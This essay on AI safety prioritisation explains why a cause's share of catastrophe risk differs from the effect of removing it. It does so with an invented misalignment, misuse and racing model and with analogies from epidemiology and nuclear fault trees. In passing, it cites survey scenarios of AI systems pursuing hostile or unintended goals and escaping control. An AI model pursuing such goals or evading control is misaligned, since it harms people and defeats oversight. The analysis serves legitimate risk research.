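# Setting priorities in AI safety: shares of catastrophe risk and the effects of feasible interventions

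## Two questions about a cause of AI risk, and a small model to answer them

Setting priorities in AI safety means deciding how to divide limited money, research time and political attention among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Writers use "catastrophe" to mean harm on a very large scale, but their thresholds differ. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. People often divide the risk by cause and give each cause a percentage.

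Suppose an adviser tells a funder that misalignment, the failure of AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intended, accounts for half of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The funder has one grant to make next, and might see that as a good reason to spend it on misalignment.

The adviser's figure is a risk share, the part of total risk that we credit to one cause when we divide the total among causes so that the parts add up to 100%. The funder needs to know how much total risk would fall if somebody able to carry out a particular programme did so. We call such a programme a feasible intervention, and the fall in total risk it would cause, compared with what would happen without it, is its intervention effect. A large share leaves room for a large effect because there is more risk to remove, but it does not show that anyone knows how to remove it, or that the grant would pay for work that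 would not otherwise be done.

A student revising for exams has much the same problem. Mathematics carries 50 of the 100 marks and history carries 20. She has spent twenty evenings on mathematics and can now expect 40 marks in it, an average of two marks an evening. The remaining material is hard, so another evening on it would gain her perhaps half a mark. She has not started revising history, and one evening on it would gain her four marks. She should revise history tonight, even though mathematics is worth more than twice as many marks and her work on it has been productive so far.

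The two marks an evening are an average over work already done. The half mark is marginal: it is what a little more work adds, given the work already done. In AI safety the marginal effect is the further fall in risk from a little more effort, given what people are already doing, and nobody can read it off a share. The largest cause may still turn out to be the best place for the next grant. The philosopher Toby Ord does recommend spending in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total, but, as *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's book, only when the risks are equally tractable or when we have no idea which is more tractable. (Tractability is the percentage of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would remove.)

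### Three causes and eight possible worlds

A model with three causes is enough to show how share and effect come apart.

Misalignment (M) occurs when AI systems pursue goals different from the ones people intended. Misuse (U) occurs when people deliberately use AI systems to do harm. Both definitions follow *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible for them. Racing (R) is competition between developers, or between states, to build advanced AI first.

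Racing differs from the other causes on the list because a race by itself harms hardly anyone. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racers put reducing risk second to reaching AGI first, which raises the other catastrophic risks. Racing is thus an amplifier, meaning a cause that does little harm alone but makes other causes more dangerous. Researchers nonetheless tend to list it beside the dangers it amplifies. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, does this with "competitive dynamics".

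The model assigns a probability of catastrophe to every combination of causes.

| Causes present | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| M | 4% |
| U | 2% |
| R | 0% |
| M and U | 6% |
| M and R | 10% |
| U and R | 4% |
| M, U and R | 14% |

These numbers are invented for illustration, and they are small and whole to make the arithmetic easy to check. The last row represents the world as it is, with all three causes present. Every other row represents a world without at least one of them. In the row for M and R, for example, developers race and their systems have the wrong goals, but nobody sets out to use AI for mass harm. From here on, a "point" means one percentage point of probability of catastrophe, so the risk to explain is 14 points.

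Misalignment and misuse do not affect each other in the model: 4 points and 2 points make 6. (Two independent dangers of 4% and 2% would really combine to 5.92%, because both might strike, and the model rounds this up.) Racing does nothing alone. Added to misalignment it raises the risk from 4% to 10%, which is 6 points more than misalignment produces without it, and added to misuse it raises the risk from 2% to 4%. The 14 points therefore break down into four pieces:

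- 4 points that need only misalignment
- 2 points that need only misuse
- 6 points that need misalignment and racing together
- 2 points that need misuse and racing together

Nothing in the model needs all three at once.

### Dividing the 14 points

We could divide the risk among its causes by starting from a world with none of them, adding them one at a time, and recording how much risk each adds, but the shares would depend on the order. Racing adds 8 points, more than half the total, if it comes after misalignment and then misuse, but it adds nothing if it comes first, because there is no risk yet for it to amplify.

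The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953. *Shapley Value* (2017), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes the method as an evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players. To apply it to risk, put causes in the place of players and probability of catastrophe in the place of winnings. Each cause then gets the average of what it adds, over every order in which the causes could come in. If v(S) is the probability of catastrophe when the causes in the set S are present, and there are n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

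φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P and i) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all the orders and P stands for the causes that come before i in a given order. Three causes have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

| Order of arrival | M adds | U adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| M, R, U | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| U, M, R | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| U, R, M | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| R, M, U | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| R, U, M | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of the six | 42 | 18 | 24 |
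| Average | 7 | 3 | 4 |

In the fourth line, misuse comes first, when no other cause is present, and adds 2 points. Racing comes second and raises the risk from 2% to 4%, adding 2 points. Misalignment comes last and raises the risk from 4% to 14%, adding 10. Every line sums to 14, so the averages do too. Misalignment averages 7 points, racing 4 and misuse 3. These are 50%, 29% and 21% of the total, so the adviser's "half" is correct.

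*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace a disaster in a system of many interacting agents back to single actions, and lists four properties that make them attractive. The parts sum to the total risk above a safe baseline. Two causes that always contribute equally get equal parts. A cause that never makes a difference gets zero. If the total is a sum of several kinds of risk, one can work out the parts for each kind separately and add them. According to Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019), no other rule of division has all of these properties.

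A quicker way to get the same figures is to give each cause the whole of any piece that needs it alone, and to split each joint piece equally between the causes it needs. Misalignment gets its own 4 points and half of the 6 it shares with racing, for a total of 7. Misuse gets its own 2 points and half of the 2 it shares with racing, for a total of 3. Racing has no points of its own and gets 3 and 1 from the shared pieces, for a total of 4. The equal split is a judgement about fairness. Removing either misalignment or racing would remove all 6 of the points they share, so there is no factual basis for assigning half of them to misalignment.

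Epidemiologists have argued over this for decades. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use the example of fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will call the condition genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will blame the diet. Rothman and Greenland argue that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and environment. A Shapley value does divide it, by convention, and whether that convention is ever useful for decisions is a separate question from whether it measures anything.

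The shares also depend on which causes are listed. Chin surveys how researchers have divided up catastrophic AI risk and finds the categories "fairly subjective". One scheme has malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI, while another has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Suppose the adviser had treated racing as a background condition that is always present, and divided the 14 points between misalignment and misuse only. Misalignment then adds 10 points whether it is added first or second, and misuse adds 4. Misalignment's share rises from 50% to 71%, although the danger is unchanged.

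Researchers have calculated Shapley shares of AI risk outside invented examples. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They then divided the change in expected harm due to AI among these factors. No single factor was the main driver across the nine models, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. Most of the inputs came from language models simulating experts, though nine human specialists supplied estimates for one scenario. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

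Because their factors multiply, they divide up the logarithm of the increase, so a factor's share can understate how much of the increase a defender would prevent by stopping that factor alone. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success and quadruples the number of attackers, so that expected harm rises eightfold, from 1 unit to 8. On the logarithmic scale, the doubling accounts for one third of the increase and the quadrupling for two thirds. But stopping only the doubling would reduce harm from 8 to 4, which removes 57% of the 7-unit increase. Stopping only the quadrupling would reduce harm to 2, which removes 86%.

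### Taking one cause away

The same comparison works for the three causes of catastrophe. The removal effect of a cause is the fall in total risk if that cause vanished completely and the others stayed the same. It equals the full 14 points minus the total risk in the row without that cause.

Removing only misalignment leaves misuse and racing, and lowers the risk from 14% to 4%, so misalignment has a removal effect of 10 percentage points. Removing only racing lowers the risk from 14% to 6%, a removal effect of 8 points. Removing only misuse lowers it from 14% to 10%, a removal effect of 4 points.

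| Cause | Shapley value | Share of total | Removal effect | Removal effect as a percentage of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 7 | 50% | 10 | 71% |
| R | 4 | 29% | 8 | 57% |
| U | 3 | 21% | 4 | 29% |
| Sum | 14 | 100% | 22 | 157% |

The causes rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between the causes differ considerably. Racing is a little over half as important as misalignment by share, and four fifths as important by removal effect. Racing's removal effect is twice its Shapley value. This is always true of an amplifier that does no harm of its own and interacts with other causes only in pairs, because the Shapley value assigns it half of each joint effect, while removing it eliminates the whole effect.

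The three removal effects add up to 22 points, although the total risk is only 14, because risk that needs two causes together is counted once for each cause. Removing either misalignment or racing eliminates the 6 points that need both, so those points are included in both removal effects. The 2 points that need both misuse and racing are also counted twice. Counting these 8 points a second time accounts for the whole difference between 14 and 22. Each removal effect correctly measures how much risk would disappear if that cause alone were removed, but the sum of the three is not an amount of risk.

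Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, work through a case with the same structure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, 35 develop lung cancer. One would have done so anyway, 4 because of asbestos alone, 9 because of smoking alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because the 21 cases that need both exposures are counted twice. Shares can also add up to more than 100% in real data. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, a global study of deaths from oesophageal cancer attributed 39.1% to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, a total of 115.8%.

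The same paper also reports such figures another way, with each joint piece on its own line. Under its assumptions, the five factors acting separately account for 41.9% of the deaths, pairs of factors for another 25.1%, larger groups for smaller amounts, and everything else for about a quarter. The four pieces of the AI model are a breakdown of this kind. It is less convenient than a single percentage for each cause, but a funder could calculate every removal effect from it, which they could not do from the Shapley shares alone.

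People get this wrong in practice. Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute over a 1970s paper in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to workplace exposures. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. The objection fails because smoking and a workplace chemical can both be causes of the same case of cancer. Someone would repeat the critics' mistake if they heard that ending misalignment would cut AI risk by 71% and concluded that nothing else could cut it by more than 29%. In the model, ending racing would cut it by 57%.

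Removal effects can also sum to less than the total when one cause can substitute for another. Sempere gives the example of ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where the first release does all the damage. If any one of them had held back, the others would have done the same harm, so each person's removal effect is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the harm. The three-cause model has no such substitutes, which is one reason its removal effects sum to more than the total. Including several reckless developers who could each cause the same disaster would lower the sum.

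The clause "all the others stayed as they are" also may not hold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that aligned systems carry a substantial misuse risk. If they are right, a world without misalignment might be more dangerous than the 4% in the row for misuse and racing. If that figure were 6%, the removal effect of misalignment would drop from 10 points to 8, the same as that of racing.

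No grant eliminates a cause of risk, so a funder who has heard that misalignment is half of the risk needs more information before choosing what to fund. The funder can first ask whether the adviser meant a Shapley share, a removal effect or something looser, and how the other causes would change if misalignment were removed. The next step is to estimate what the available programmes would change, followed by what they would cost and how much others already spend. The funder can then choose a combination, since two programmes may affect the same jointly caused part of the risk. The result can be checked against expert rankings of AI risks and the experience of health and environmental agencies that ranked their problems by size. In some cases the share is the right guide, and it is worth identifying those cases before paying for a year of estimates.

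## Find out what the share measures and what removing the cause would do

The funder should begin by asking the adviser where "half" came from. Most percentages for AI risk come from surveys, which differ a lot in their questions and respondents. Two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same catastrophe over the same period and someone has accounted for any overlap between the causes. Even then, a figure may be the probability of a scenario, a Shapley share or a removal effect, and these can differ greatly for the same cause.

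### Which catastrophe, and by when

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey about existential catastrophe to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance. 75 replied, and the results came out in 2021. The survey defined existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One of the organisers reported in a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a different survey, that the median respondent put the risk due to AI at 10% with no time limit and at 5% within 50 years. Judging by those medians, about half of the risk lay more than 50 years away. A slow-moving cause could account for much of the 10% but hardly any of the 5%, so a funder who cares about the next few decades needs to know each cause's share of the 5%.

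The organisers also defined "due to AI" widely, counting any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a war in which AI was a significant risk factor, and a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A funder worried only about mass death would want a different total, and probably different shares of it.

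The other survey had 44 respondents and asked only about catastrophes that happen because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. That excludes deliberate misuse, so one would expect a figure below 10%, but the median was 30%. Dividing that by the 10% from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett would give misalignment a share of 300%. The two organisers discussed possible reasons for the gap in the comments. Of the respondents to the narrower question who named an employer, 5 of 27 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave a median of 70%, compared with 1 of 43 in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. That survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to give lower estimates. Whatever the reason, the part and the total used to calculate a share have to come from the same people answering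 the same set of questions.

The newest split by cause comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date, and for the most likely primary cause. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers on cause, competitive pressure 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use 0%. Malicious use may have received 0% partly because the outcome was so severe. An attacker with an AI-designed pathogen could kill millions of people without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Such an attack would count under the definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which includes more than a million deaths within five years. The experts in that study put at least 10% on each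 of 18 risks, so their figures add up to more than 100% and cannot be shares of one total.

### How broadly someone has described each cause

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett then asked their respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of several scenarios. In one, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AI systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The remaining options were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other". The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other".

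In these results, misuse looks about as important as a hostile superintelligence when each scenario is considered separately. But three of the five scenarios describe misaligned AI, and the median respondent's total for those three was 50%. Misuse had only one scenario, so it was unlikely to reach a similar total. One adviser could cite this survey in good faith to claim that misalignment is half of the risk, and another could cite the same answers to claim that no scenario is much likelier than any other.

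This will happen with any list of causes. A broader description is always at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and usually more so. "Misuse" gets a larger number than "biological attack with AI help", and "loss of control" a larger one than either of two ways of losing control. The broader heading may be sensible, but a grant pays for a particular programme, which might address only one of the three misalignment scenarios. The funder should therefore ask for the figure for the part of the problem the programme addresses, and compare causes at a similar level of detail.

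The medians also don't show how much the respondents disagreed. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Each person's answers summed to 100%, but the medians of such answers need not, and the six medians here add up to at most 82.5%.

Overlap is harder to spot than breadth. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used rules to settle some cases of it. For example, if AI caused a war that would not otherwise have happened, and someone misused AI in that war, they counted the case as war. Kauk's categories are less clearly separated. "AI race" covers competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it, and "rogue AI" covers the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. A developer that rushes to release a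 system it cannot control fits both. In the prompt, Kauk acknowledged that causes can interact and told the models to choose the most important driver.

Health statisticians do something similar. According to *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, the Global Burden of Disease study assigns each unit of health loss to a single "proximal" cause, a practice that grew out of the need to record one cause of death per patient. If causes were independent of each other, removing one would reduce health loss by exactly the amount attributed to it, but the paper argues that they rarely are.

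### Which quantity the percentage expresses

In the three-cause model, a cause's share depends heavily on what the question means. If the question is how the catastrophe would happen, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked, misaligned systems do the damage in 10 of the 14 points (6 of which also need racing) and deliberate attackers do it in the other 4. Racing gets no share because it never does the damage itself. If experts were instead asked to name the primary cause, as Kauk asked the language models, and they all accepted the three-cause model, they would probably all name misalignment.

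| Meaning of the percentage | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each scenario, given a catastrophe | 71% | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| Respondents naming it as the primary cause | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley share | 50% | 21% | 29% | 100% |
| Removal effect as a percentage of the total | 71% | 29% | 57% | 157% |

Racing's share of the risk goes from zero to more than half depending on what the share measures, even though the facts stay the same. A survey of scenarios would badly mislead a funder deciding whether to work on racing, because such surveys tend to count an amplifier's effect as part of the dangers it amplifies. Checking whether a set of figures adds up to 100% also doesn't help much in working out what they mean, since three of the four rows do.

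Kauk's 88% belongs in the second row. It is consistent with every model rating loss of control only slightly more important than competition, because a vote for one cause doesn't show the margin. Kauk also warns that the answers are not independent judgements and likely echo training data, including published polls of experts. They are a poor basis for spending money, though they show what a chatbot is likely to tell a funder who asks.

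Public health has struggled for decades with percentages like these. In *Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health*, Krieger (2017) criticises several attempts to force the causes of health to sum to 100%. One is the County Health Rankings, an influential American project that assigns 40% of health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Its organisers want to influence how people allocate resources.

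Another is the 1981 study of the causes of cancer by Richard Doll and Richard Peto, which the US government commissioned to help set priorities. As Krieger recounts, they warned that a balance sheet adding up to 100% would be inappropriate where causes interact, but then published a table whose best estimates add up to 97%. Readers have since treated the table as a complete division of cancer among its causes. Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, with a new line giving the total as 200 or more and a note that the suggested figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

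Krieger describes another confusion, between what explains differences in risk and what causes the risk. In 2015 two researchers reported in *Science* that a tissue's lifetime cancer risk correlates at 0.81 with its number of stem-cell divisions. They squared this to get 65% and concluded that two thirds of cancer is due to chance. The 65% helps explain why colon cancer is more common than bone cancer, but it does not limit how much of either disease people could prevent. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If all developers raced equally hard, racing would explain none of the difference in risk between developers, but ending it might still remove most of the danger.

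### Equal shares with different removal effects

Even a correctly calculated Shapley share does not determine how much risk removing the cause would eliminate. Suppose two causes, A and B, together produce a risk of 10 points, and neither produces any risk without the other. A might be a group that wants to cause mass deaths and B an AI system that is willing to help. A cause's Shapley share is the average risk it adds across the two orders in which the causes can be added. Whichever comes second adds all 10 points, so each has a share of 5 points, but removing either would eliminate all 10.

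Now suppose that either cause is enough. A and B might be two developers, each about to release the same dangerous system. Whichever is counted first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each again has a share of 5 points. But if one developer cancels its release, the other still releases the system and the risk stays at 10%, so the removal effect of each is zero.

These are the ends of a range. Let s be the risk in points when only one of the causes is present, and suppose it is the same for both. A adds s if it comes first and 10 − s if it comes second, so its average is 5 whatever s is. The removal effect is 10 − s. As s rises from 0 to 10, the removal effect falls from 10 to 0, while the share stays at 50%. If s were more than 10, as it might be for two rival powers that keep each other in check, removing one of them would increase the risk.

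The removal effect of a cause is what it adds when it comes last, after all the others, while its Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order. Causes reinforce one another if each adds the same or more when more of the others are present. A cause then adds the most when it comes last, so its removal effect is at least as large as its Shapley value. Causes substitute for one another if each adds the same or less when more of the others are present, and the removal effect is then at most the Shapley value, because a cause adds the least when it comes last. If a cause adds the same amount in every order, the two measures are equal. The causes in the three-cause model reinforce one another, which is why each has a removal effect larger than its Shapley value.

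Real lists of AI risks probably contain causes of both kinds, and then ranking by share can be badly wrong. Suppose two reckless developers could each cause the same 12-point disaster, and misuse adds a separate 4 points, for a total of 16. Each developer has a Shapley value of 6 points (37.5% of the total), and misuse has 4 points (25%). Ending misuse would remove 4 points, but stopping only one developer would remove none, because the other could still cause the disaster. The cause with the smallest share therefore has the largest removal effect. Stopping both developers would remove 12 points, so a rule that binds them both may reduce the risk a great deal even though persuading only one of them would not reduce it at all.

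Krieger writes that when different causes produce an outcome, the fractions attributable to each must add up to more than 100%. This is true of causes that produce the outcome only together, but not of causes that can substitute for each other. In the same example of the two developers and misuse, the effects of removing each cause add up to only 4 of the 16 points.

### Contribution and sensitivity in nuclear risk analysis

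Engineers who assess nuclear reactors use separate names for quantities that people discussing AI risk tend not to distinguish. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident such as damage to the reactor core. The accident is called the top event, and the failures and errors are called basic events. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the accident, but would not be enough to cause it if any one of them were removed.

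Haugen and Rausand set out the main measures in *Importance of Basic Events*. Q is the probability of the accident, and qᵢ is the probability of basic event i. Q(1ᵢ) is the probability of the accident if event i is certain to happen, and Q(0ᵢ) is the probability of the accident if event i cannot happen.

- Birnbaum importance is Bᵢ = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = Q(1ᵢ) − Q(0ᵢ), with the probabilities of all the other events held constant.
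- Improvement potential is Q − Q(0ᵢ) = Bᵢ × qᵢ.
- Criticality importance is Bᵢ × qᵢ / Q.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing event i has occurred, given that the accident has occurred.

Improvement potential is another name for the removal effect, and criticality importance is the removal effect as a fraction of total risk. Birnbaum importance measures sensitivity, the change in total risk per unit change in one event's probability. Fussell-Vesely importance measures involvement, the chance that an event belonged to some combination sufficient for the accident, whether or not the accident would have happened without that event.

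When causes can replace each other, the share of risk that involves a cause can differ from the share that removing it would eliminate. In the two 10-point cases above, suppose that A and B are both certain to be present and that the 10% is the chance of one further unlucky event.

| Measure, for A or for B | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 50% | 50% |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 100% | 100% |
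| Criticality importance | 100% | 0% |

If either developer's system is enough to cause a disaster, then after a disaster both developers have been part of a sufficient combination. Each therefore has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%, but a criticality importance of zero, because the disaster would have happened without that developer.

Two failures can have the same contribution but different sensitivities. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a developer loses control of a dangerous system (probability 0.01) and nobody then contains it in time (probability 0.5). If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The only minimal cut set contains both failures, so each has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%. Each also has a criticality importance of 100%, since preventing either failure would prevent every catastrophe.

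Birnbaum importance is 0.5 for loss of control and 0.01 for failed containment. Lowering the probability of losing control by one percentage point, from 1% to 0%, removes all 0.5 percentage points of the risk, while lowering the probability of failed containment by one point, from 50% to 49%, removes only 0.01 points. The first change reduces the risk 50 times as much as the second, although the two failures contribute equally to it.

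Loss of control may still not be the better thing to fund, because cutting a 1% risk by one percentage point means eliminating it, which could be far harder than raising the chance of containment from 50% to 51%. Halving either probability would halve the total. Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the system, not on how likely the event itself is, which Haugen and Rausand note as a possible weakness. It gives the value of a reduction of a given size, so the funder still needs to know how large a reduction a programme could achieve.

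Haugen and Rausand recommend a measure of contribution, criticality importance, for deciding what to repair first. It is the probability that a component caused the failure, given that the system has failed. They recommend Birnbaum importance for deciding where to look for better data. An analyst can start with rough estimates and then refine those for the events to which the total is most sensitive.

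Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tool that already makes this distinction for AI. The tool splits possible futures into branches, such as worlds where most of the danger comes from one AI system and worlds where it comes from several, and users enter their own probabilities. For each branch, it displays the probability that the branch is real and ends in catastrophe, which is the branch's contribution to the total. It also displays the derivative of the total with respect to each number entered, which corresponds to Birnbaum importance. In one example, a user who raises the chance of catastrophe in a world with several powerful AIs from 10% to 15% sees the total rise by 2.2 points, a sensitivity of 0.44. These derivatives show users which of their beliefs most affect their overall estimate, but not whether anyone can change the world in the corresponding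 way.

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised that decisions are best judged by their effect on a measure of total risk, such as the frequency of core damage. The committee accepted importance measures as a substitute when that effect is hard to calculate, for example when deciding which of a plant's many components need special treatment.

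The committee had reservations even there. Analysts classify components by threshold, and some applications treat a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1. Other applications use different thresholds, and the committee said that the relationship between these choices and core damage frequency was unknown. It also said that components which matter little individually may matter a lot as a group, as the two reckless developers do. It wanted the experts who make the final classification to see the results of alternative methods and the effect on total risk.

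### An impossibility theorem from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have proved a result about a measure closely related to the risk share. They often want to know how much each input to a model contributed to its output, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to a prediction about a loan. A popular method called SHAP uses Shapley values for this, with inputs in place of causes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only these values can tell how the output would respond to a change in one input.

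Their theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. A complete method gives parts that sum to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline cases. A linear method, in their sense, treats each input on its own whenever the output is simply a sum of separate functions of the inputs. Now take two possible responses to a change in one input, such as the output rising and the output falling, and ask a user to say which is true on the basis of the parts alone. Let specificity be the lowest probability that the user correctly answers "rising" across all the models where the output rises, and let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "falling" across all the models where it falls. Whatever rule the user follows,

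specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who flips a coin scores 0.5 on both and does equally well.

The proof constructs a model for any chosen value of an input's part and any chosen behaviour of the output near the case in question. It keeps that behaviour near the case and changes the function elsewhere until the part has the chosen value. This is possible because the method compares the case with a baseline, so the function's behaviour far from the case affects the result.

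The theorem requires an input that can vary continuously around its current value, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. It also requires a baseline that includes cases outside that neighbourhood, and a set of possible models rich enough to contain the bent functions, as the set of ordinary neural networks is. For a model that is linear in its inputs, the parts do reveal the response correctly.

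Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case result matters in practice. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether SHAP could identify which way the output would move and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but none was reliable everywhere.

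*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the theorem as an unsurprising statement that linear summaries cannot capture very complicated models, and gives its own impossibility result for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The criticism seems a little unfair, since Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples need only a few linear pieces. But the remedy in *Sum-of-Parts* is relevant to AI risk. It scores groups of inputs instead of dividing everything among single inputs, much as the four pieces of the three-cause model include a separate entry for the 6 points that need both misalignment and racing.

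The theorem applies only partly to risk shares. It does not cover the effect of removing a cause that is either present or absent, because two values are too few, but the example of two causes with equal shares already settles that case. The theorem fits better when a cause comes in degrees, such as how hard developers race. But its comparison with random guessing assumes a user who rules out none of the bent functions. A funder may be confident that more racing does not make the world safer, and so already know the direction of the effect. That knowledge comes from understanding racing and does not depend on anyone having calculated a share.

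Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely, then querying the model directly by changing the input and observing the output. The funder can't rerun the world without misalignment, but can ask the adviser how likely a catastrophe would be if misalignment disappeared and everything else stayed the same. This takes fewer judgements than calculating Shapley shares. With three causes, the removal effects require four probabilities, one for the world as it is and one with each cause removed in turn, while the shares require all eight rows of the table. With ten causes, the removal effects require 11 probabilities and the shares require 1,024.

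## Estimate what a feasible intervention would change

To estimate the effect of a feasible intervention, the funder should first describe it precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it had happened. "Reduce misuse" is too vague. A better description includes an actor, an action and a date, such as "By the end of 2027, the national government passes a law requiring AI developers to verify the identity of customers who want access to certain dangerous capabilities."

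The funder also has to write down the baseline, which is what would happen without the programme. If the government would probably pass a law anyway, a campaign for it adds little, even if the law works well.

The table gives six estimates for the identity law in the three-cause model, where misuse has a removal effect of 4 points. All the numbers are invented.

| Estimate | Question | Figure for the identity law |
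|---|---|---|
| Adoption | How much does the programme raise the chance that the government acts? | From 10% to 90%, so 0.8 |
| Coverage | How much of the misuse risk does the law reach? | 0.8 |
| Efficacy | How much of that risk does the law stop while it works? | 0.9 |
| Durability | For how much of the period does it keep working? | 0.9 |
| Displacement | How much of the risk it stops returns by another route? | One fifth |
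| Added risk | What new danger does it create? | 0.06 points, because thieves could steal the records of dangerous requests |

The first four figures multiply, so the law prevents 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.07 points of risk. Displacement adds back a fifth of that, or 0.41 points, and the new danger adds another 0.06. The law therefore lowers total risk by 1.6 points, which is only 40% of the risk from misuse, even though every figure in the table is favourable.

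The result is sensitive to how likely the law is to pass without the programme. If that chance were 60% instead of 10%, the programme would raise it by only 30 percentage points, and the programme's effect would fall from 1.6 points to 0.6.

Multiplying the estimates works only if each one takes the earlier ones as given. For example, legislators might agree to the law only after exempting small developers. The funder should then estimate coverage for the weakened law, since that is the one likely to pass.

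### Attributable fractions and partial change

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the difference between what a cause contributes and what a programme can change. Their usual measure of a cause is the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases of a disease that would not have occurred without a particular exposure. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives the formula as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected with no exposure. For example, Richard Doll estimated in 1950 that England and Wales would have had 1,875 lung cancer deaths without smoking instead of 11,189, a fraction of 83%.

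The attributable fraction is the removal effect as a percentage of the total, which is 71% for misalignment in the three-cause model.

Mansournia and Altman point out that the measure assumes an intervention that eradicates the exposure, whereas many people keep smoking despite laws and programmes to help them stop. It also assumes that removing one exposure leaves the others unchanged, although people who give up smoking may drink less as well. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* adds that former smokers may stay at higher risk than people who never smoked. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* gives a more realistic example, a tax rise that cuts the number of cigarettes people smoke by 5%.

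The generalised impact fraction allows for partial change. It is the fraction of cases that a programme would prevent by moving people from their current levels of exposure to lower ones. In the notation of *Potentially preventable incidence of diabetes due to risk factor modification*, with signs and primes written out in full, it is

(Σ PᵢRRᵢ − Σ P′ᵢRRᵢ) / Σ PᵢRRᵢ

where Pᵢ is the fraction of the population at exposure level i now, P′ᵢ is the fraction at that level after the programme, and RRᵢ is the risk at that level relative to people with no exposure.

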